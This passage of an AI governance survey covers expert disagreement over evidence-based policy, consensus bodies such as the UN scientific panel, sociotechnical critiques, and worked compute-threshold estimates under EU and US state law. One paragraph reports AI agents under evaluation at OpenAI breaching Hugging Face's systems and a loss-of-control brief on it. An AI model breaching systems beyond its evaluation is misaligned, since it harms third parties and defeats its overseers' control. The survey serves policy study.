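| Using training compute to decide whom a rule covers | Wants rigorous studies to set the criteria | Acceptable now for process rules |
| Limiting what developers may build or release | Demands strong evidence of risk | Weak evidence may justify waiting |

On most rows the two groups want the same information but differ on whether the law should compel it yet, and even that difference has shrunk. In July 2025 all 17 people who wrote the statement, with three new colleagues, recommended that governments require major developers to disclose more about their safety practices, including to the public, and protect outside researchers who act in good faith. They also acknowledged that the tobacco industry had exploited inconclusive studies to hold off regulation. California moved in the same direction when Newsom,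 a year after vetoing SB 1047, signed SB 53, which is mainly about transparency.

The hypothetical rule from the start is a process rule. It requires developers above a compute threshold to test their models and report truthfully. Both groups could probably support a version of it, though they might argue over the threshold. If the legislature also banned the sale of any model that hadn't passed the test, the rule would become substantive, and the 2024 authors would want much stronger evidence that the danger was real and that the test detected it.

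Some of the 15 rules are hard to classify. One would let courts compare a developer's safety documents with those of its competitors. Casper and colleagues call this a process rule, but a company that loses a lawsuit because its rival had a better shutdown plan will in effect have to improve its own. They intend this pressure, and they argue that without a duty to keep records, lawyers will advise companies not to write dangers down. Still, an opponent could fairly call the rule a substantive standard that no legislature debated. Casper and colleagues reviewed seven jurisdictions in February 2025 and found that none had adopted this rule. The European Union had fully adopted nine of the other rules, and the United States had fully adopted one, a national AI safety institute.

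The critics may also underestimate the cost of some process rules. They write that a registration rule applied to the wrong company creates some extra paperwork. An independent risk assessment costs much more. They reply that the major developers have already promised to do risk assessments, but that doesn't help a university lab or small company that the rule covers by mistake.

### What the consensus bodies had produced by late 2026

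Bommasani and Casper both helped write the first full *International AI Safety Report*, published in 2025, so their dispute is not about whether synthesizing evidence is useful. The British government commissioned the report at its 2023 AI summit, and Yoshua Bengio led the 96 experts who worked on it. The 30 countries invited to the summit, the UN, the EU and the OECD nominate an advisory panel, according to the UK government's *International AI Safety Report* page. Under the procedures in the UK government's *International scientific report on advanced AI safety* (2024), the writers should work toward consensus, explain where experts disagree and why, and note dissenting views if differences persist. They also use work that isn't peer-reviewed, and judge each source by its originality, impact, and openness about methods and limitations.

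In the interim version of the report, experts disagreed about what AI could already do, how it would develop, and how likely it was to cause mass unemployment or help terrorists, according to Computer Weekly's *Report highlights disagreement among experts on AI safety*. They broadly agreed that people should judge the dangers of openly released models by marginal risk. This gives a regulator a way to frame the question, though the experts still disagreed about the answer. Bommasani considers the report the best synthesis available, but he would not ask its writers to form consensus as well, because the synthesis alone takes more than a hundred people many months.

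The Singapore Consensus has the narrower aim of listing priorities for technical safety research. Singapore's government convened scientists in April 2025 and again in May 2026, and Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) wrote up the second meeting. More than 100 people from 13 countries contributed, including staff of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Alibaba and Huawei and of the British, Japanese and Korean government institutes. Casper was one of three lead writers. The contributors updated the 2025 list and added a fourth area, society's resilience to AI failures and misuse, because recent incidents had shown that prevention alone was not enough.

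The executive summary reports a high level of agreement and no dissent. It is easier to agree on research topics than on laws, and the writers say theirs is not a policy document. They chose topics on which competing companies and countries lose little by cooperating, with an exception for sensitive intellectual property. A companion report on AI agents, systems that take actions on a user's behalf, draws on developers' accounts of their own practices. It sets out ten principles, but the evidence behind them varies, and the hardest cases, such as many agents interacting, are still research problems.

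Two remarks in the document support Casper's side of the argument. The contributors write that existing methods could have prevented many recent incidents, and that better methods will achieve little unless developers have stronger incentives to use them. They also judge the science on child sexual abuse imagery comparatively mature and say the main obstacle is getting companies to adopt shared standards and safeguards that withstand tampering, so waiting for more evidence would make little sense in that area.

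The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI most closely resembles the IPCC. According to the panel, the General Assembly created it by consensus in August 2025. It has 40 members from every region, including two each from the United States and China, and Bengio co-chairs it with the journalist Maria Ressa. The members first met in March 2026 and published a preliminary report on July 1, days before governments met in Geneva to discuss AI governance. Bengio has held a leading position in all three projects, so officials who find the same conclusion in each should not count it as three independent confirmations.

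The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has a mandate to document both agreement and disagreement and, like the IPCC, to be relevant to policy without prescribing it. The panel writes that its preliminary report (2026) represents a "broad consensus," though no member has to endorse every point. It also concludes that policymakers face an evidence dilemma, because proof may arrive too late to act on.

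In *UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence* (2026), Tucker, Dignum and three colleagues at Umeå University in Sweden argue that the panel smoothed over its disagreements. They wanted to know which points its members had disputed, and they ask the panel to use calibrated language and to publish how it reaches conclusions, what happens to minority views and what interests its members hold. They also point out that the panel warns that developers conduct many of the safety assessments of their own systems, yet relies heavily on developers' evidence for its claims about what AI can do. Dignum supported creating the panel and sat on the UN advisory body that recommended it.

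Experts may also leave things out of a text in order to agree on it. The panel's definition describes AI systems as machines that perceive, learn and act. Salvaggio (2026) objects in *How the UN’s Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI* that this definition leaves out the people who build the systems, and that policies based on it may do the same. The omission is not surprising, because forty experts can agree more easily on a definition that assigns no responsibility than on one that does.

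The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI did better with its first thematic brief, on an incident in the summer of 2026 in which AI agents under evaluation at OpenAI breached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The panel's announcement, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), separates what the incident showed from what might happen with more capable agents. It doesn't predict a severe loss of control or treat the uncertainty as reassuring. This is a reasonable way to handle the extreme outcomes that critics say the IPCC plays down. The panel also worked quickly, releasing an unedited version of the brief on September 21, while the incident was still fresh. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* (2025) had recommended short reports on urgent topics well before the panel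 existed.

Bommasani wrote his paper before the UN formed the panel, and added a footnote doubting the panel's future after President Trump's remarks at the United Nations in September 2025. The panel has since published a report, and plans its next annual report for a meeting of governments in May 2027. But so far it has mostly reported where its members agree, and Tucker and colleagues could find no account of how they reach agreement. Until the panel publishes one, Bommasani's claim that AI policy lacks a mechanism for forming consensus remains at least partly right.

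## The case that technical tools cannot replace legal and social judgment

Sociotechnical and legal scholars argue that the choice of which questions to ask about AI settles a good deal of policy before anyone builds a tool or convenes a panel of experts. An official who asks researchers how dangerous a model is has chosen to examine the model rather than who uses it, on whom, and whether those people can refuse.

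Suppose a city wants software to help decide which families need an urgent visit from a social worker. A machine learning group would probably test whether the predictions are accurate and whether the errors fall more heavily on some families than others. A lawyer or sociologist would ask what happens to a family after a false alarm, whether tired staff ever overrule the software, and whether the city should spend the money on more social workers. Testing the model more carefully would not answer these questions. According to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *A Conceptual Model to Guide AI Risk Governance Strategies*, even well-executed model evaluations are not enough, and people who manage AI risk should also ask whether they are intervening at the right point and holding the right parties responsible.

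The word "safety" may also narrow the question. Tech Policy Press' *The Siren Song of AI Safety* made this complaint in late 2023, as the American and British governments were setting up AI safety institutes. It drew on scholarship about US prisons, where calls for safety had turned demands for structural change into administrative projects. The comparison is loose, but a legislature that has paid for a testing institute could easily feel it has dealt with AI.

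### Why translating research for officials is not enough

Universities often urge researchers to "translate" their findings for policymakers, which in practice tends to mean writing a shorter text in plainer words. Oduro, Marwick and colleagues (2025), in *Troubling translation*, observe that people present translation as a way to achieve both interdisciplinary collaboration and evidence-based policy. They think this view leaves out most of the work. From two case studies, they conclude that researchers also have to build relationships with officials and practitioners and navigate the "uneven terrain" where these groups meet.

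One case is the US AI Safety Institute Consortium. NIST, the federal agency for measurement and standards, announced it in February 2024 to bring together companies, academics, government researchers and civil society groups. In its call for members, NIST sought expertise in "socio-technical methodologies" as well as in measurement and system design. More than 600 organizations were interested and NIST chose about 200, according to *NIST Establishes AI Safety Consortium* (Crouse, 2024). Members signed a research agreement and paid $1,000 a year, according to VentureBeat's *White House touts new AI safety consortium*.

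Social scientists could therefore join the U.S. AI Safety Institute's consortium. In September 2024, however, academic and civil society leaders at a listening session still asked the institute to include sociotechnical perspectives in its evaluation frameworks, according to the Institute for Advanced Study's readout, *U.S. AI Safety Institute Listening Session with Academic and Civil Society Leaders* (2024). The Trump administration then turned the institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Tech Policy Press' *Shaping AI Standards to Protect America's Most Vulnerable Tech Innovators* notes that the consortium kept its broad aims and had grown to more than 280 organizations, but argues that successful collaboration is hard to imagine because industry dominates the new center and the administration disregards academia and civil society. That is an opponent's judgment, but a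 membership agreement evidently gave nobody a lasting say in what the government chose to study.

The other case, described in Data & Society's *Public Technology Leadership Collaborative*, is a network of the same name with more than 500 scholars, practitioners, and local, state and federal officials. It matches officials with experts, lets officials learn from one another, and helps them respond quickly when policy questions arise. Its steering committee includes people from the University of Washington, Cornell, Columbia and Georgetown, as well as Erie Meyer, a former chief technologist of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau. Meyer reports never having had such access to leading researchers in ten years of work in government and technology regulation.

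Meyer also co-wrote *Troubling translation* with three people who work at Data & Society, whose policy staff work closely with the network. All four know the Collaborative from the inside, so their paper is more useful for explaining how it works than for judging whether it is effective. Meyer's praise shows that one official valued the relationships, but it doesn't show that they led an agency to write better rules.

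Their conclusion is still plausible, and it affects when policy centers and machine learning groups should consult officials. A policy brief written at the end of a technical project comes after the researchers have chosen the problem, the data and the measure of success. An official consulted a year earlier might have asked for something else. Oxford partly addresses this by giving doctoral students a policy co-supervisor, although the co-supervisor is a policy scholar rather than an official who has to write a rule.

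### What engineers leave out when they abstract

The argument predates the current interest in AI governance. *Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems* (Selbst, boyd and colleagues, 2019) directed it at machine learning researchers who were trying to make algorithms fair. Computer science students learn early to treat a system as inputs, outputs and a relationship between them, and to ignore everything else. This habit, called abstraction, lets them solve a problem once and reuse the solution. The paper argues that abstraction fails for fairness, because fairness is a property of a court or a job market and not of the software used in it.

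The main example is a score that estimates the risk that a defendant will miss a court date, which judges see when deciding on pretrial release. The designers might guarantee that racial disparity in treatment will stay below a certain level if courts use the recommended cutoffs. But judges follow such scores inconsistently. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the software flags 20% of defendants in one group and 22% in another. A judge who jailed everyone flagged, and nobody else, would produce a gap of two percentage points. A judge who released half of the flagged defendants in the first group and none in the second would jail 10% and 22%, a gap of 12 points. The software would be working as promised, but the guarantee holds only if judges always follow the software's recommendations.

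Selbst and colleagues use the term "framing trap" for an analysis that covers the software but leaves out the judge who uses it. Widening the analysis to include the judge leads to a second problem, which they call the portability trap. Software fitted to one court may mislead in another, even in the same country, but computer scientists value code that works anywhere. Joint projects face this conflict because an agency wants a tool that fits its own procedures, while conference reviewers are likely to prefer a general method.

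The formalism trap comes from trying to capture a contested idea in a formula. Journalists at ProPublica found that the error rates of a commercial risk score called COMPAS differed between racial groups. Its maker, Northpointe, answered that the score was equally accurate for each group. Both were using a recognizable idea of fairness, and there was no mathematical way to determine which was right. Selbst and colleagues think the choice has to depend on the setting. If software screens résumés, wrongly passing an applicant wastes a little of the employer's time, while wrongly rejecting one can end that person's chances. In a criminal court, wrongly labeling a defendant as high-risk can keep that person in jail.

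Legal ideas of fairness also depend on procedure. Under US regulators' hiring guideline, it is a warning sign if one group's selection rate is below 80% of another's. An employer that hires 50% of male applicants and 35% of female applicants has a ratio of 70%. A programmer can train a model to meet the 80% threshold. In law, though, the ratio is only the start of the argument. The employer may answer that its test is related to the job and necessary for the business, and the applicant may then point to an equally effective test that discriminates less. A model can meet the threshold without anyone having examined these questions.

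Selbst and colleagues wrote about fairness software, and their argument does not automatically apply to every governance tool. For example, the number of operations in a training run does not depend on a judge's opinion. Problems arise when a legislature attaches a legal duty to that number, because people will then change their work in response.

### Fixes that need more fixes

Selbst and colleagues describe two further traps. Designers may fail to see that a new technology will change the institution that adopts it, or that the best solution may not involve technology. For example, a court that buys a risk score might start to care more about whatever the score predicts. If the court's real problem is missed hearings, it might do better to help defendants with transport and childcare. The second trap is the techno-solutionism that Reuel and colleagues warned their own readers about.

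A technical fix can also create the need for another one. For example, because text watermarks may not be reliable, schools and publishers turn to software that guesses from the writing itself whether a machine produced it. Some of that software is inaccurate and biased against non-native English speakers, as Guha, Lawrence and colleagues (2024) point out in *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem*. A school that uses it therefore needs to give accused students a fair way to respond.

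*The Benchmark Trap* (Branford and Kraft, 2026) describes a similar pattern in how researchers compare AI models. When models master the established benchmarks, researchers write harder ones. Branford and Kraft don't think better test items will end this cycle, because part of the problem is that people use scores to sell models and to steer research toward their own goals.

The democratic objection concerns who makes these choices. Selbst and colleagues write that communities should be able to keep arguing about what counts as fair and change their laws accordingly. Fixing one definition in code means taking a side, and doing so without an open process is undemocratic. The hypothetical rule on testing for dangerous abilities shows how this might happen unintentionally. If the agency adopts a benchmark of virology questions as its official test, the people who wrote the questions have in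 effect decided, without a vote by any legislator, that "dangerous" refers to biological weapons and not to fraud.

Taken too far, this objection would also rule out relying on experts for building codes and drug trials, as governments have long done. Those experts usually work under procedures that let outsiders see a draft, object to it and ask for changes later. An agency could treat a benchmark the same way by publishing its reasons for choosing it and reviewing the choice every year. A technical committee would then find it harder to make policy unnoticed, though the public would still depend on critics who understand the test well enough to object.

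### Rules that nobody can carry out

Guha and colleagues make the legal version of the case. They write that computer scientists propose measures that may be illegal and that lawyers propose rules that may be technically impossible. Their article is itself joint work. Guha was studying for degrees in law and computer science at Stanford, and the 11 authors include law professors, machine learning researchers and Bommasani, who later pressed for scientific consensus.

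In AI research, "alignment" means getting a system to pursue the goals people intend. Guha and colleagues apply the word to regulation. A rule is vertically misaligned when it doesn't fit the harm it is supposed to prevent, and horizontally misaligned when its goals conflict with one another or with other things society values. For instance, a regulator checking a hiring model for racial bias may need data on applicants' race that a privacy rule discourages the employer from collecting.

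Guha and colleagues give the fear of biological weapons as an example of a poor fit. In 2023, MIT researchers reported that within an hour chatbots had given students with no scientific training worrying pointers on how to cause a pandemic. Guha and colleagues found substantially similar pointers by browsing Wikipedia. If a model adds little to what a library offers, they reason, a government might do better to control the laboratories that can make pathogens and the companies that sell the materials. Models have improved enormously since 2023, so a regulator would have to repeat the comparison with current ones, but where in the chain to intervene is still a good question.

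They then ask whether anyone could comply with the four most common proposals and whether an agency could run them. They call a proposal technically feasible if engineers already agree on the methods needed to carry it out.

| Proposal | Technical difficulty | Institutional difficulty | Conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Disclosure** of information about models | Some of the information may be impossible to collect | Agencies need expertise to know what to request and to check it | Can be ineffective or self-defeating, and burden some companies more than others |
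| **Registration** with the government | The criteria may not track risk | Too many entries, evasion, and coordination among agencies | Government learns more, but independent evaluation may suffer |
| **Licensing** before operation | Hard to set one standard for models with many uses | Supervision and enforcement | May protect established companies from competitors |
| **Auditing** | Hard to find uniform criteria that an agency can apply | Keeping auditors independent | Effective but expensive |

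Licensing does worst. An earlier policy brief on the same research, from Stanford's institute for human-centered AI (Stanford HAI, 2023), estimates that a government would need months or years to set up an agency and write its standards. It adds that requiring licenses could hold back safety research by groups with little money, presumably including many university laboratories.

The hypothetical rule combines disclosure with a kind of self-audit, so it has the difficulties of both, and the agency might not employ anyone who can recognize a poor test.

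Guha and colleagues leave politics out of their analysis, though they acknowledge that legislators sometimes knowingly pass an imperfect scheme because nothing better can get through. A weak registration rule may do more good than a well-designed audit rule that fails to pass, and a legislature can't decide which to support from an analysis of feasibility alone. Their first column can also change, because engineers may later develop methods they lacked in 2024.

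### The reply from technical governance researchers

Technical governance researchers don't claim that tools are enough, so they can accept most of this and treat the table's first column as a list of work to do. They argue that tools give institutions more choices. A regulator who can't check a company's claims has to trust the company, restrict its product or do nothing. With a reliable way of checking, the regulator can permit the product on a condition and find out whether the company meets it, though the legislature can still decide that the condition is a bad idea.

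They can add that a law nobody can check depends on the honesty of the people it covers. A skeptical paper from the Hoover Institution supports this point. It argues that even if rules on how people use AI look feasible, that doesn't make rules on developing more capable AI feasible. The knowledge is public, computing power is for sale, and no country can limit by itself what everyone else builds. The paper identifies three structural obstacles, one of which it calls the verification problem. Verification researchers agree that this obstacle exists but hope to reduce it. Even if they succeed, one country's law will not bind another's developers, so governments would still have to negotiate.

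Britain has the opposite problem, with good tools but little law to support them. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) credits the UK AI Security Institute with finding dozens of vulnerabilities in advanced models before their release. Nonprofits around the world have adopted its testing tools. But the institute can't compel any company to share a model, and its early access depends on the companies' goodwill and has been under threat. Better tests might make companies more willing to cooperate, but only Parliament can give the institute a legal right of access.

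### What the two sides really disagree about

Much of the dispute is about emphasis. Oduro and Kneese write that they don't mean to devalue technical interventions, and point out that safety engineers have long studied the social side of the systems they work on. In a one-page guide, Data & Society (2024) asks policymakers to complement technical audits with continuing evaluation of how AI affects people where it is used. Reuel and colleagues list measuring such effects among their open problems. The two sides have also written together. David Krueger, who wrote with Casper against waiting for proof, and Victoria Krakovna, another AI safety researcher, co-wrote *Research Agenda for Sociotechnical Approaches to AI Safety* with Curtis, Iyer and colleagues.

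Machine learning groups and sociotechnical scholars disagree about who should choose the research question. A machine learning group can treat a government's request, such as one for a way to tell whether a data center is training a large model, as a well-defined problem. A sociotechnical scholar will want to know why that request got a research program when tenants rejected by screening software did not. The scholar may also conclude that nobody should build the tool, an answer that has no obvious place in a catalog of technical problems.

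The other real disagreement is over who has power over a finished tool. Branford and Kraft recount how OpenAI paid Epoch AI to create FrontierMath, a difficult mathematics benchmark, and how the two kept the arrangement private until OpenAI announced its o3 model. OpenAI's promise not to train on the problems was only verbal. Even if the problems were excellent, outsiders could not know how far to trust the announced score.

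Engineers can partly limit this kind of power. For example, they could design a chip that reveals only whether it is in a permitted country. Someone still has to decide which countries are permitted, who receives the information, and what happens to an owner whose chip is somewhere else. A policy center is better placed than a machine learning group to argue over those terms, but it has far more influence over them before the tool is built than after a government has bought it.

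## Can training compute stand in for risk?

Legislators who want to regulate the riskiest AI models need a way to identify them, and so far they have mostly used training compute, the number of operations in a training run. Compute serves as a proxy because risk is hard to measure directly, but it is useful only while compute and risk rise and fall together.

Technical governance researchers have done the most to promote compute thresholds, largely because a developer can calculate a model's training compute before the model exists. The 2024 statement on evidence-based policy called for rigorous studies before legislators settled on such criteria. A sociotechnical scholar would add that training compute doesn't account for who uses the model and on whom. Some machine learning researchers also object that the relationship between compute and ability changes too quickly to write into law.

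### Two ways to count

A developer can start from the model. Language models process text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token of training text, running the model forward to make a prediction takes about two operations per weight, a multiplication and an addition. Working backward to find out how each weight should change takes about four more. If *P* is the number of weights, which researchers also call parameters, and *D* is the number of training tokens, the total is

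*C* ≈ 6 × *P* × *D*.

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) give this formula for "dense" models, which use all their weights on every token. Many newer models are mixtures of experts, which send each token through only part of the network, so only the active weights count. *UberWeb* (2026), a paper on training data, applies the formula to Trinity Large, which has 400 billion weights but uses only 13 billion per token. With 17 trillion training tokens, the result is 1.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Using all 400 billion weights would give about 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which is 31 times too high and would wrongly put the model above the EU's threshold.

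The guidelines contain an error that a machine learning group would probably have caught. Their formula for training compute leaves out some work that grows with the length of the text a model handles at once, which is acceptable if the model is big enough. Under the guidelines, a model is big enough if its number of parameters is well above one-twelfth of the number of tokens in the input. A model with a billion parameters would pass with an input of several billion tokens, so the test excludes practically nothing. The research behind the test uses the model's width instead of its parameter count. Width is how many numbers represent each token inside the network, usually thousands. The error does little harm because providers may choose any method that is accurate to within 30%.

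The other method starts from the hardware:

*C* = *N* × *L* × *H* × *U*.

Here *N* is the number of chips, *L* is how many seconds they ran, *H* is the peak speed of each chip and *U* is their utilization, the fraction of that peak they achieved. Chips fall short of their peak because they spend some time waiting for data and for one another.

### Llama 3.1 405B, counted twice

Meta released Llama 3.1 405B in July 2024 and published enough about it for anyone to try both methods. According to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), it is a dense model with 405 billion weights, and Meta trained it on 15.6 trillion tokens:

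6 × (4.05 × 10¹¹) × (1.56 × 10¹³) ≈ 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

Meta gives the same figure. That isn't much of a check, because Meta probably used the same formula.

The chip-hours are a better one. Meta reported 30.84 million hours on H100 chips for this model, or about 1.11 × 10¹¹ chip-seconds. NVIDIA, which makes the H100, lists its peak speed as 989 trillion operations per second in the 16-bit number format that Meta used. Meta put utilization during the main phase of pre-training at roughly 40%:

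(1.11 × 10¹¹) × (9.89 × 10¹⁴) × 0.40 ≈ 4.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

This is about 16% higher than the first result. Some of the reported hours may have gone to restarts after hardware failures, or to work after pre-training. If the first figure is right, average utilization over all the hours was about 35%, which is believable. Both counts use Meta's own numbers, so their agreement shows that those numbers are consistent with each other. Outsiders would need other methods to check whether they are true.

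The hardware method is easy to get wrong. Leaving out utilization gives 1.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP, enough to classify this model as a "frontier model" in California. NVIDIA also lists a peak of 1,979 trillion operations per second for a coarser 8-bit format, and using that speed by mistake would double the estimate. An agency that receives a hardware estimate should therefore ask for the number format, the utilization, and the evidence for both.

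### The thresholds in law

President Biden's executive order, now revoked, set a training compute threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP, and the EU's AI Act sets one of 10²⁵. Llama 3.1 405B was trained with about four times the European threshold, but well below the American one.

In Europe, crossing the threshold creates a presumption that the model poses "systemic risk." The guidelines tell developers to estimate compute before a large pre-training run begins. A developer that expects to cross the threshold must notify the Commission within two weeks and report its estimate and how it reached it. The developer may argue that the model is not among the most advanced, but it bears the burden of proof, and its duties continue while the Commission decides. Promised safeguards don't help its case, because the Commission treats them as a way to manage the risk, not as evidence that the risk is absent. The Commission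 can also designate a model below the threshold if it has equivalent capabilities or impact.

In its guidelines, the European Commission uses a lower threshold, 10²³ FLOP, along with what a model can do, to help decide whether it is general-purpose. A model that can only transcribe speech or only play chess is outside the category even if its developer used 10²⁴ FLOP to train it. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the law authoritatively.

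The Commission gained the power to enforce these rules on August 2, 2026 (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). By then the threshold already seemed outdated. In February, LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) listed a review of it among the Commission's plans for the year. In April, Bertuzzi (2026) wrote in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that tens of models would probably exceed it in the coming months. Experts and EU governments had asked for an update, but the Commission had not committed to one.

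California's SB 53 applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ "integer or floating-point operations," according to AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a copy of the statute. Counting integer operations prevents developers from avoiding the law by switching number formats. The law uses compute to identify the models it covers, but its heaviest duties apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

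The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* now uses the same definitions as California's law, with an exception for academic research at New York's colleges and universities. It takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1421* (2026). The original act covered models that had cost more than $100 million in compute and models distilled from them for more than $5 million, according to A&O Shearman's *New York enacts Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*. Legislators later removed the cost test and the distillation provision, according to Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). Developers now have one American definition to follow instead of two, but New York gave up the only provision in these state laws written for small models that learn from large ones.

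### What goes into the total

The Commission's general rule is to count all compute that contributes to the model's capabilities, and it gives examples. The state laws are much less detailed about what to count.

| Compute spent on | EU guidelines | California and New York |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | Count it | Count it |
| Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning | Count it | Count it |
| Generating private synthetic data, including rejected samples | Count it | Not mentioned |
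| Generating synthetic data that is publicly available | Leave it out | Not mentioned |
| Training a "teacher" model for distillation | Leave it out | Not mentioned |
| Failed experiments and exploratory research | Leave it out | Not mentioned |
| Evaluations and red-teaming | Leave it out | Not mentioned |

Synthetic data is text that a model writes for use in training. If a developer generates 100 samples and keeps the best ten, the Commission counts the computation used to generate all 100. Meta used a similar method for Llama 3, called rejection sampling, in which the model writes several answers and developers train on the best. Writing a token takes about two operations per weight, or 8.1 × 10¹¹ for the 405-billion-weight model. Even if California adopted the Commission's rule, Meta would have had to generate about 77 trillion tokens, five times as much text as it used for training,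 to reach 10²⁶ operations.

The Commission excludes public data because, once synthetic data is online, nobody can reliably tell it apart from other public text. A developer can therefore lower its compute total by publishing its synthetic data.

Meta also trained several small models on different mixtures of data to predict which mixture would suit the large one. The Commission would leave out the compute for these small models, because Meta used only the lessons from them in building the final model. For the same reason, the compute for an abandoned training run does not count unless the developer reuses the run's weights.

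Whether a teacher model's training counts toward its student's total makes the largest difference. Meta used the 405B model to improve its smaller models during post-training. The smallest has 8 billion weights and was trained on about 15 trillion tokens, which took 7.2 × 10²³ FLOP, far below the European threshold. If the teacher's training counted too, the total would be about 3.9 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and a model small enough to run on a good home computer would be presumed to pose a systemic risk. Excluding the teacher's training avoids this, but the total then omits much of the compute behind the small model's ability. The compute used to generate non-public text with the teacher still counts, and a trillion tokens of it would add 8.1 × 10²³ FLOP, more than the small model's entire pre-training.

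The Commission generally treats a company that modifies another's model as a provider in its own right if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. For Llama 3.1 405B that is about 1.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and the Commission acknowledges that few modifications are that large at present. A company that can't find out or estimate the original compute has to use a third of the legal threshold instead, about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP for a model with systemic risk. The California Assembly's *SB 1047* analysis describes a simpler rule in the state's vetoed bill, a fixed threshold of 3 × 10²⁵ operations for fine-tuning a covered model, whatever the size of the original.

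SB 53 is less clear. When a developer fine-tunes an existing model, the statute also counts the computing power used in the original training run, so a start-up that downloads a very large model and adjusts it slightly would apparently have a frontier model. But the statute defines a frontier developer as a person who "has used, or intends to use" enough computing power to meet the threshold. This most naturally covers only developers who use that much themselves, which would exempt the start-up. A court could read the two provisions differently, and the legislature could remove the doubt by adding a sentence.

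### Why compute might work as a first filter

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) summarizes the case for regulating compute made by Sastry and colleagues and by Heim and colleagues. Large training runs are detectable because they need buildings full of chips and a great deal of electricity. Chips are excludable, meaning that governments can restrict who gets them, which is much harder with a published algorithm. Compute is also quantifiable. Excludability depends on a small number of companies making the most advanced chips, and Ansari warns that this concentration may not last.

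Another advantage of compute thresholds is that they can give regulators earlier warning than evaluations, which require a model to test. A developer has to reserve chips long before it trains a large model, so it can tell a regulator in advance that it will cross a threshold. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Ramiah et al., 2025) calls for limits on compute partly to allow intervention before anyone creates a model that people can't control.

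Compute is also expensive, so a rule based on it excludes most people without a list of exemptions. At an assumed price of $2 per chip-hour, the hours that Meta reported for Llama 3.1 405B would have cost about $62 million. A threshold at that level leaves out nearly every university group and small company.

A compute threshold can be useful without measuring risk accurately. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) describes the threshold as an "initial filter" that selects models for closer examination, with other evidence determining what should happen to them. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) likewise says the main reason to use thresholds is that they easily identify potentially dangerous systems, "albeit imperfectly." A filter can still work with many false alarms if the closer examination takes few resources, but not if it misses many dangerous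 models, because those won't be examined further.

### How the link between compute and ability shifts

Ansari also cites the machine learning researcher Sara Hooker, who argued in 2024 that the relationship between compute and capability is not stable enough to support fixed thresholds. Two models from that summer illustrate the problem. NVIDIA trained Nemotron-4 340B on 9 trillion tokens, using about 1.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which is above the European threshold. Meta's Llama 3.1 70B took about 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which is below it. Yet in Meta's own comparison, published in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models*, the 70B model did better on nine of the ten benchmarks with scores for both. On a set of competition mathematics problems, it scored 68% and Nemotron scored 41%. Meta chose the benchmarks and some of the testing conditions differed, but a gap that large is hard to attribute to those factors alone.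 The 70B model had also benefited from the larger Llama during post-training, and its FLOP count reflects almost none of that help.

Algorithms are also improving. Ho and colleagues, cited by Ramiah and colleagues, estimated in 2024 that the compute a language model needs to reach a given level of performance had been halving roughly every eight months. If that pace held for three years, an ability that took 10²⁶ FLOP at the start would take about 4 × 10²⁴ at the end, less than half the European threshold.

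This suggests that thresholds should fall over time, but most of the pressure in Europe is to raise them. Ansari reports that the compute behind leading models has doubled about every six months, and that one group of researchers recommends raising the European threshold to 10²⁶. Both positions can be right because they assume different purposes for the threshold. A threshold meant to find the most advanced models has to rise as developers spend more, while one meant to find every model above a fixed level of danger has to fall as training becomes more efficient, so one number can't serve both purposes for long. The AI Act mostly has the first aim. It defines high-impact capabilities by comparison with the most advanced models, and the Commission says this does not refer to a fixed level. But a model that could help someone make a weapon does not become safer when a better model comes out,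 so a legislature worried about weapons should want the second kind of threshold.

Heim and Koessler discuss adjusting the count to measure "effective compute," which gives a developer's operations more weight when it uses better algorithms. This would probably track ability more closely, but it would lose much of the appeal of raw compute, because the regulator would have to estimate how much better each company's algorithms are, and companies keep those secret.

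Training compute also leaves out the computation a model uses to reason when it answers a question. A 500-token answer from a 405-billion-parameter model takes about 4 × 10¹⁴ operations. If the model first works through the problem in 50,000 tokens, it uses about a hundred times as many and may solve something it would otherwise have gotten wrong, but its training compute is the same. This omission matters more than it did in 2023 because developers now rely more on this extra computation. A law could try to convert one kind of compute into the other, but *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* cautions that the conversion rate may vary from task to task.

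Distillation weakens the link further, because a model can be trained on a stronger model's outputs with very little compute, as DeepSeek showed with R1. Small amounts of well-chosen data can also help some models more than others. When Meta's researchers added practice problems from two mathematics benchmarks at the end of training, their 8B model's scores rose by 24% on one benchmark and 6.4% on the other, while the 405B model hardly improved. Part of that gain may be practice for the test. But if small models generally gain more from additions that take little compute, thresholds will be least reliable for the models that most people can afford to modify.

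Simulations that MIRI summarizes suggest that compute thresholds would not stop developers who split training across many sites unless governments also tracked chips and ran whistleblower programs.

Critics have shown that training compute is a poor measure of how dangerous a particular model is. Their case against using it to filter for the largest new models is weaker, partly because the alternatives also have faults. Benchmark scores arrive late and developers can influence them, and revenue is a better measure of a company's ability to pay for compliance than of what its model can do. European rules let officials add models below the threshold and let developers contest their models' inclusion, which addresses much of the criticism on paper. Whether this works in practice depends on whether the Commission finds out about dangerous models that nobody has to report.

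### What data would settle the question

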